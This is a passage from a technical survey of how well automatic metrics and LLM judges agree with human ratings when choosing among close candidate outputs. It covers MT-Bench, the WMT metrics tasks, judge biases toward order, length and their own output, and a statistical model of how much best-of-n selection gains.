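| Summary a | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Summary b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

The most probable scores tie, but the weighted scores put b ahead. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 answers for each summary. In this example, an estimate from 20 samples would typically be off by about 0.13, enough to hide a small difference.

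On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The best earlier metric, UniEval, reached 0.474, compared with 0.385 for BARTScore and 0.225 for BERTScore. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval reached 0.401. GPT-4's result fell to 0.500 without the evaluation steps and to 0.502 without the weighting.

The unweighted version scored higher on Kendall's tau, however, at 0.446 against 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. Their version of tau counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong, so a judge that gives two close summaries the same score doesn't risk ordering them wrongly.

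### Marking errors

In their second paper, *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 mark errors as human MQM raters do. The prompt contains the same three worked examples for every language pair, and the model labels each error as critical, major or minor, worth 25, 5 and 1 points respectively. On WMT's 2023 test, whose data no participant had seen, GEMBA-MQM ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the best version of XCOMET and 85.9% for BLEU. XCOMET scored higher on a combined measure that gives half its weight to single segments.

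A list of errors is easier to check than a single score, and it revealed a fault in an early version of the prompt. GPT-3.5 had marked "16.50 Euros" as a currency error in a correct translation from Czech. Such "locale convention" errors made up 32% of the errors it marked. When Kocmi and Federmann removed this category from the prompt, the model moved about half of these errors to other categories and no longer marked the rest. They also advise caution about results from GPT-4, because its training data may include published test sets and OpenAI can change the model at any time.

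### MT-Bench and agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) extended LLM judging from translations and summaries to chatbot answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, math and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The table shows how often two judges agreed on answers to the first question.

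| Judges compared | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (pointwise) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

MT-Bench is famous for the right-hand column, which shows GPT-4 agreeing with people more often than people agree with one another. But that column leaves out every case in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict. This removes 36% of cases when GPT-4's pairwise verdicts are compared with people's votes, and 42% when its pointwise scores are used instead. Many of the excluded pairs are presumably close, and a selector has to choose between close candidates too.

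Measuring agreement between individuals also puts people at a disadvantage to the judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote 67% of the time and individual people 81%, though the human figure probably counts each person's own vote as part of the majority.

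Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of pairs when the models were similarly good, and on nearly all pairs when one was much better.

A model can misjudge answers to problems that it solves correctly on its own. On an MT-Bench question about the total price of some books, GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when it answered directly. As a judge comparing answers of $115 and $295, it correctly worked out parts of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295. In 20 tests on math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the candidates and then used its own solution as a reference.

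Other researchers have trained models to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, the judge used for MBR in 2024. They are usually smaller and cheaper to run than a leading general model. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, on 20,000 human votes. Before training, it gave the same verdict for at most 16% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Training raised this to 65%, the same as GPT-4. Its agreement with people reached 85.5% when ties were excluded, but only 56.8% when they were included. Trained judges can be less flexible. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that a judge trained without reference answers did poorly when the prompt contained one, and that a judge trained with them did poorly when the prompt had none. It also reports that JudgeLM still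 tended to choose the first answer.

### Order of presentation

Judges respond to a text's position, length, formatting and familiarity of style as well as its quality, and these biases matter most when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to whichever text comes first. If the two texts deserve 7.0 and 8.0, the better one wins in either order, but if they deserve 7.0 and 7.2, whichever comes first wins. A bonus for length, formatting or a familiar style also changes the verdict only if it is larger than the difference in quality.

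Researchers measure the effect of order by showing the judge each pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues first tested pairs of very similar answers, both generated by GPT-3.5 for the same MT-Bench question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. They then had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models.

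| Answers compared | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two by GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

LLaMA-13B had no chat training, and its answers were much worse than GPT-3.5's. The order of the answers affected the verdict on 28 of the 80 questions when both came from GPT-3.5, but on only one when one came from GPT-3.5 and the other from LLaMA-13B.

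Two other studies found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4's verdicts conflicted most often when its scores for the two answers differed by no more than one point. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges and found that the order effect depended strongly on the difference in quality and only weakly on the length of the texts.

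*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking systems. The same would hold for a selector if the two candidates were about equally good, because choosing the wrong one would matter little. But two answers can look equally good to a judge when only one is correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct choices. The judges were right on 60–69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same after the two answers were swapped. When the verdict flipped, their first verdict was right on only 47–51% of pairs, no better than chance.

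A judge's verdict can flip when the two texts swap places, either through random variation or because the judge tends to choose one slot. Under a simple model in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge prefers one text and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order. Its verdict then flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the texts and picks the first slot with probability q, the verdict flips with probability q² + (1 − q)². The study estimates q at about 0.88 for Gemma, a Google model, which implies that 79% of its verdicts flip, more than random variation alone can explain.

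Judges differ in which position they prefer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, found that on average they favoured the first position in every language and on every criterion.

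Scoring candidates one at a time avoids this problem but has a related one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which a rubric listed the scores from 1 to 5 and found that judges tended to choose scores in certain positions. Averaging over balanced orders removed this tendency but did not always improve agreement with people.

### Length and style

To test whether a judge prefers longer texts, researchers often lengthen an answer without adding information. Swapping the order of two texts can't reveal this preference, because it doesn't change which one is longer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

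Another way to measure length bias is to compare judges with people on ordinary answers, since a longer answer may be better. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than people's, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points stronger. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer responses slightly less than people did. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how evaluators can correct for length with a regression.

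Style tests change only the presentation of an answer. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives a judge the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and asks which is more faithful to the facts. Because the content is identical, any systematic preference must come from something other than quality. However, the study always shows the two versions in the same order, so the result also includes any preference for the first or second position. *Justice or Prejudice?* added fake citations to answers and found that their effect on judges depended on the citation format.

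In best-of-n selection, candidates from one model may be similar in quality but differ in length and layout. A judge with a small preference for long answers would then choose the longer candidate in many close cases, and repeating the comparison or swapping the candidates' order would not reveal the mistake.

### Resemblance to the judge's own output

To test for self-preference, Zheng and colleagues compared how often each model won according to different judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited for a firm conclusion, because judges also favoured some other models and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

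Liu and colleagues used G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, to score summaries by GPT-3.5 and by professional writers. GPT-3.5's summaries got higher average scores even in the group where people preferred the human-written ones. This may be because a model applies the same criteria when it writes and when it judges. However, the people who had compared these summaries hardly agreed with one another, so their preferences were a weak standard for checking the scores.

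Self-preference is also hard to separate from order effects. Who Judges Matters compares answers in both orders and counts a flipped verdict as no preference. This keeps a preference for one position from looking like a preference for a model family, but it hides real favouritism in judges whose verdicts often flip.

Judges may also favour answers that resemble those of a more capable model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on math problems where one of two models had the right answer. When the weaker model was right, judges often identified the correct answer less than 20% of the time. The stronger model is usually right, so these failures have little effect on average accuracy.

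As with BARTScore, a judge's bias toward output like its own does the most harm when the candidates come from several models. If they all come from one model, the bias affects their scores about equally and mostly cancels out.

### A test of 21 judges

The largest of these comparisons between judges is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models by nine providers, from Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used three sets of answer pairs:

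- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had judged;
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct;
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

They report agreement with the human or correct verdicts as *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

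If guessing would be right on 50% of pairs, a judge that is right on 85% has a κ of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The table shows κ for seven of the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
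| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap *kappa deflation* and attribute it to chance agreement, but it also comes from the handling of ties. The percentages leave out pairs that people rated as ties, while κ covers all pairs and counts a tie as a third verdict. If chance agreement is one third, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement on all pairs. So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, about 20 come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

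That 65% is close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023 and to the 63% agreement between two people, so a better judge may not score much higher on MT-Bench. The judges differ much more on JudgeBench, where κ ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be poor at recognising a correct answer.

Judges have improved quickly on JudgeBench. When *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the test, a GPT-4o judge that wrote its own answer before comparing the candidates scored 57%. Norman and colleagues used a different prompt and found that GPT-4o chose correctly on 67% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 96%.

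The standard program for loading RewardBench's data puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. κ would also be zero for every judge, because observed agreement would equal the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid these problems.

### Consistent but wrong

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges evaluate the same pairs three to five times. *Test–retest reliability* measures how well a judge's repeated verdicts on identical prompts agree, where 1 means the verdicts never change.

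| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges but one of the least accurate. Repeating a prompt reveals only random variation. A judge that prefers the first answer, longer answers or a plausible mistake does so in every run, and so reaches the same wrong verdict each time. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be right only half the time if the order were random.

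Making a judge more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgements to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency when the two answers swapped places rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it agreed with people about as often as before. Feng, Meng and colleagues analysed over a million judgements in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) and concluded that the value of consistency depends on whether the judge leans towards the correct answer.

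Norman and colleagues also calculated position bias, defined as how far the first slot's share of wins differs from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss order effects that go both ways. For example, MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but flipped on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. The largest values are also hard to reconcile with the flip rates. If Qwen 3 8B had picked the first slot 69% of the time, at least 38% of pairs would have flipped, twice the reported rate. Frequent ties could explain the discrepancy, since they lower both slots' share of wins. The flip rate is therefore probably the better guide.

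The study found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But this measure doesn't hold quality constant, and PRIMEAPE found a clear preference for longer answers in two of the same models by comparing them with people. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that judges no longer favour length, because they used only one prompt. They also tested only English text and turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Such reasoning may help, since weaker judges in the 2025 comparison of pointwise and pairwise verdicts became less stable when they had to answer without an explanation.

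### Newer models

Stronger judges tend to depend less on order and length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for recent MiniMax models. The effect of meaningless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.96.

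*PlaylistEval* (2026) found a similar difference in judges that compare answers about long videos. After the answers swapped places, Qwen-3.8-Max chose the same slot in 14.8% of cases and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 21.6%, while two weaker models did so in nearly half. In BayesJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either slot, but its verdict on 142 pairs of summaries depended on their order.

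## Agreement with human raters on outputs for the same input, 2020 to 2026

Much of the reputation of metrics and LLM judges came from ranking whole translation systems, where correlations with human ratings above 0.9 were common. From 2020 onward, researchers examined what these correlations depended on and began to test metrics on translations of the same source text, which is closer to a selector's task.

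### Outlying systems

The organisers of WMT 2019 noticed that metrics agreed well with human raters across all the systems in a language pair, but often poorly across the best few. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the top four systems. Metrics seemed to stop working once translations were good.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) used the same data to test how the correlation between metrics and human raters changes with system quality. It ranked the systems from worst to best and computed the correlation for each group of four or eight consecutive systems. With four systems, the correlation was unstable at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the raters for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share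 three systems. The correlation fell among the top English–Kazakh systems, none of which came near human quality, and rose among the top English–Chinese systems, the best of which did.

Mathur and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the systems' similar quality rather than their high quality. If the raters' scores for four systems don't differ significantly, a metric can match the raters' order only by chance. They also cite a 2019 finding by Fomicheva and Specia that metrics were better at distinguishing among good sentences than among bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high quality itself is the problem.

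A single very bad system can inflate the Pearson correlation between a metric and human ratings. Pearson's r is built from products of deviations from the mean, so one system far below the rest can contribute most of the total. Any metric that scores this system far below the others then gets a high correlation, however it ranks the rest. Pooling outputs from easy and hard inputs inflates the correlation in the same way.

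Mathur and colleagues identified such outliers from the human scores s alone:

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

Systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5 were removed as outliers. If five systems score 73, 72, 71, 70 and 40, the median is 71 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 31, with a median of 1. The last system has a z of about −21 and is removed, while the first has a z of 1.3 and stays. Medians work better than the mean and standard deviation because an outlier would distort those. The table shows correlations before and after the removal. YiSi-2 is a reference-free metric that compares the translation with the source.

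| Language pair | Outliers | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 1 of 11 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

When Mathur and colleagues removed the two outlier systems from the English–German data, YiSi-2 no longer correlated with the raters' scores, and BLEU no longer looked almost as good as YiSi-1. For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised the correlations, because most metrics had scored that bad system too high. Reporting only the correlations without outliers would hide this error.

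### Pairs and ties

Pairwise comparison counts each pair once, so a single extreme text can't dominate the result. But many pairs of translations are tied. In eight sets of WMT ratings from 2022 and 2023, raters found no errors in 19% to 63% of the translations. If half the translations of a source text are free of errors, about a quarter of the pairs are ties for that reason alone. Metrics such as BLEURT and COMET almost never give two different texts the same score, while an LLM that counts errors often does.

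Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed a measure for this in *Ties Matter* (2023), which gives a metric credit for predicting a tie where the raters also have one:

accuracy = (C + T) / N

Here C is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, T is the number that both treat as ties, and N is the number of all pairs. *Tie calibration* lets metrics with continuous scores predict ties. It counts two texts as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold, chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy on the test data.

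Suppose raters find no errors in three translations and one major error in the fourth:

| Translation | Raters' score | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0 | 0.88 |
| c | 0 | 0.85 |
| d | −5 | 0.84 |

Without a threshold, the metric gets the three pairs with d right and the three ties wrong, for an accuracy of 3/6. With a threshold of 0.03, it correctly ties a with b and b with c but wrongly ties c with d. Its accuracy rises to 4/6, and no other threshold does better. Treating all six pairs as ties would also give 3/6.

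This metric makes no mistake as a selector, since it picks a, which has no errors. The accuracy includes pairs that don't affect the choice. Calibration can also turn small differences into ties, but it can't break existing ties. A judge that gives both translations 95 gets no credit if the raters preferred one, although a selector that broke the tie at random would be right half the time.

### Good translations of the same source

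In 2024 and 2025, WMT's organisers computed this accuracy for each source text separately and averaged the results. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) measured how much such grouping matters in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* They used MQM ratings of English–German paragraphs from WMT 2023 and Spearman's correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks). They first computed the correlation over all translations pooled together, then computed it for each source text and averaged the results. Finally, they kept only source texts whose translations were all free of major errors.

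| Metric | Pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.193 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| chrF | 0.262 | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| BERTScore | 0.355 | 0.325 | 0.134 |
| COMET | 0.578 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEURT | 0.618 | 0.449 | 0.220 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.682 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| MetricX-23, no reference | 0.683 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.614 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

The last column covers fewer texts than the first. When Agrawal and colleagues drew random samples of that smaller size from the pooled data, the pooled correlations hardly changed, so the smaller number of texts doesn't explain the fall.

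The trained metrics' agreement with human raters fell the most when the comparison was limited to translations of a single source. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because developers train these metrics to predict the quality of one translation at a time. BLEU's agreement rose, which they attribute to its original purpose of comparing several translations of one text. Differences between references may also contribute, because some use wording that any translator would choose and others don't. This raises or lowers BLEU for all translations of a source, so the effect cancels out when those translations are compared with each other.

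Metrics that don't use a reference agreed with human raters about as well as those that do, which is useful for selection because a reference is seldom available. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 to mark errors, stayed the most reliable among good translations, but it often marked no errors in GPT-4 translations where the raters had found some.

A selector could also stop generating candidates as soon as one is good enough. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested whether metrics recognise error-free translations, which should score at least 99% of a metric's maximum. Nine of the 15 metrics did not score them that high. GEMBA-MQM identified these translations best. WMT26 (2026) made detecting error-free segments a separate task.

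Evidence from other kinds of text is similar. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the chatbots were close in quality, and much of BARTScore's lead in summarisation came from comparing systems that clearly differed in quality.

### Why closeness lowers the gain

Gao and colleagues' model of random error, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed, predicts this fall even if the metric itself gets no worse. If σ is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates for one input and s is that of the error, the within-input correlation between score and quality is

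ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Let e(n) be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. The winner's score is on average e(n) × √(σ² + s²) above the mean, and the share of this lead that reflects quality is σ² / (σ² + s²). Multiplying the two gives

expected gain in quality = ρ × σ × e(n)

A perfect selector would gain σ × e(n), so the recovery equals ρ for any number of candidates. The spread of quality affects the gain both directly and through ρ. The next table uses an error spread of 1 and four candidates. The third column gives the chance that the metric orders two random candidates correctly, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

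| Spread of quality | ρ, or recovery | Pairs in the right order | Gain | Gain of a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 85% | 1.84 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 halves a perfect selector's gain but cuts the real selector's gain by more than two thirds. At a spread of 0.5, the real selector would need more than 1,000 candidates instead of four to get back to a gain of 0.73.

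This model can be applied to Agrawal and colleagues' figures by treating their rank correlations as rough values of ρ. The model predicts BLEURT's fall from 0.449 to 0.220 if the metric's errors stay the same and the spread of quality shrinks to 45% of its original value. That is plausible, since translations without major errors mostly score between −4 and 0. But GEMBA-MQM's smaller fall, from 0.462 to 0.368, would require the spread to shrink only to 76%. Both metrics scored the same translations, so a narrower spread can't be the whole explanation. Probably either GEMBA-MQM made smaller errors on good translations than on bad ones, or BLEURT made larger errors on good translations than on bad ones.

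However, a selector's errors on different candidates are not always independent. If it overrates a style that all the candidates share, the error has little effect on their ranking, so the selector does better than its errors on single texts suggest. It does worse than those errors suggest if it rewards something that varies between candidates, such as length.

### What mistakes between close candidates cost

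Choosing the worse of two nearly equal candidates loses little quality, but metrics make this mistake more often when candidates are close. In the model, when the spread in candidate quality falls from 1 to 0.5, the metric misorders 35% of pairs instead of 25%, and the average loss compared with perfect selection barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.28. The loss shrinks clearly only when the spread is far below the metric's error, and by then the selector does hardly better than a random choice. In that case, generating one candidate may be better than paying for 16 and a judge to rank them.

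The argument fails altogether when candidates have similar scores but differ in quality, as when one contains a wrong year or name, which COMET hardly penalises. It also fails when developers use the choices to train a model. A slight preference for longer text does little harm in a single choice between equally good outputs, but training on thousands of such choices can make all of the model's answers longer.

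### WMT 2025

In the largest test before 2026 of metrics on translations of the same source, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. They chose difficult source texts and used paragraphs instead of sentences. Raters scored only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most in wording, so the test leaves out many inputs with nearly identical translations.

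For single texts, they used the accuracy with tie calibration. For systems, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares how strongly the metric's scores and the raters' scores support one system being better than another. Each pair of systems scores 1 − |p(raters) − p(metric)|, where p is the p-value of the comparison between the two systems. A metric therefore loses part of a point when its scores clearly separate two systems but the raters' scores do not, even if it ranks them in the right order. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

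| Metric or judge | Uses a reference | Same-source accuracy | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER, with the reasoning model o3 | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GEMBA-v2, with GPT-4.1 mini | no | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.524 | 0.681 |
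| TASER, with o3 | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | no | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | no | 0.193 | 0.509 |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric at ranking systems, but at ranking translations of the same text it was well behind chrF, which only compares sequences of characters. It was also just below SENTINEL-CAND, a control that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference, and so can't measure whether the meaning is right.

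SENTINEL-SRC, the other control, gives all translations of a source the same score, so it predicts a tie for every pair. Its accuracy of 0.193 should therefore be the share of pairs that the raters tied. A metric that ordered every pair at random would get about half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. YiSi-1's accuracy of 0.558 is not far above that. If YiSi-1 predicted no ties, it ordered about 69% of the untied pairs correctly.

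Claude 4's accuracy was below 0.40, probably because it gave many translations identical scores, as GPT-4 had done in 2023 when it scored many of them 95, and not because it ordered pairs worse than chance. The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error whenever the raters preferred one translation. If so, coarse scores account for part of the gap between LLM judges and older metrics, and finer scores or a random choice between tied texts would narrow it.

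Lavie and colleagues list several possible reasons for the unusual results, without settling on one: the difficult sources, the longer segments, the resulting smaller number of segments, and the wider range of languages and translation quality. They ruled out the use of soft pairwise accuracy as the explanation for the strong system-level results of string-based metrics, because ordinary pairwise accuracy, which ignores how certain each comparison is, gave almost the same results.

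Access to references also matters. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore used reference translations, while the general-purpose LLMs did not. TASER's same-source accuracy was 0.549 with a reference and 0.499 without. The string and embedding metrics also depended on reference quality. Their system-level scores were 0.14 to 0.16 lower for language pairs whose references ranked in the middle of the human evaluation than for pairs whose references ranked first. GPT-4.1's score was 0.03 lower, and those of several smaller LLMs were higher.

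A selector for new text has no reference, so it can use the metrics at the top of this table only by treating other candidates as references, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, are closer to this situation. On those pairs, TASER scored 0.528, MetricX-25 0.514, GEMBA-v2 0.512 and GPT-4.1 0.496, so LLM judges and trained metrics performed about equally well.

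### Systems tuned to the metrics

Some of the translation systems in the test had used automatic metrics in training, for example as part of a reward. This biases those metrics in the systems' favor, which inflates their scores and makes the metrics appear to agree less with the raters. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

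| Metric or judge | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The gap between the trained metrics and chrF mostly closed. COMET-22's deficit shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning explains much of its poor result for systems. Some of the change may come from the smaller set of systems, since several small LLM judges that probably nobody trained against lost up to 0.09. Lavie and colleagues did not repeat the same-source comparison in this way, so it is unknown how much tuning also lowered the trained metrics' results there.

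### Translations that fail completely

Average accuracy doesn't show how well LLM judges detect very poor translations. Some systems translated into the wrong language or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could find translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using the threshold that worked best for each metric. For English–Serbian, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 74% and Claude 4 reached 73%, compared with 86% for a second human rater, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF.

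For best-of-n, filtering out candidates in the wrong language may matter more than ranking the rest, because one failed translation is worse for the user than many slightly awkward ones. But filtering helps only if at least one candidate is in the right language, and a model that misidentifies the dialect it should use may get all of them wrong.

Small differences in metric scores are a poor guide to human ratings, even for whole systems. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems gives 80% confidence that their BLEU scores differ significantly, but that 3.0 points are needed for 80% confidence that human ratings also significantly favor the higher-scoring system.

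### How far raters agree

All these results were measured by treating the human ratings as correct, but in WMT 2025 the ratings were hardly repeatable for some languages. When the second rater's scores were used to identify the translations that the first rater had scored below 10, the F1 was 98% for Egyptian Arabic, 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. SENTINEL-SRC, a metric that doesn't see the translation, also reached 13% for Russian. The two raters marked similar numbers of errors, so the totals didn't show how much they disagreed about individual texts.

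Noise in the ratings lowers every measured correlation. Let h be the correlation between the ratings and true quality within an input. If the metric's errors and the raters' errors are independent,

measured correlation = ρ × h

and the correlation between two equally good raters is h². Suppose two raters correlate at 0.5. Then h is 0.71, and even a perfect metric would reach only 0.71. A metric with a measured correlation of 0.45 would have a true one of 0.64, and its true recovery would also be higher than the measured one. If the metric makes the same mistakes as the raters, however, for example by preferring fluent text, the correction makes it look better than it is. Metrics trained on such ratings may well do that.

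*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, includes unusually many ratings per text. Ten professional annotators each scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If all of this spread were random, one rater would correctly order two translations that differ by 5 points only 59% of the time, and the average of ten raters would do so 76% of the time. The real figures should be somewhat better, because part of the spread comes from some raters being stricter than others, which doesn't affect the order.

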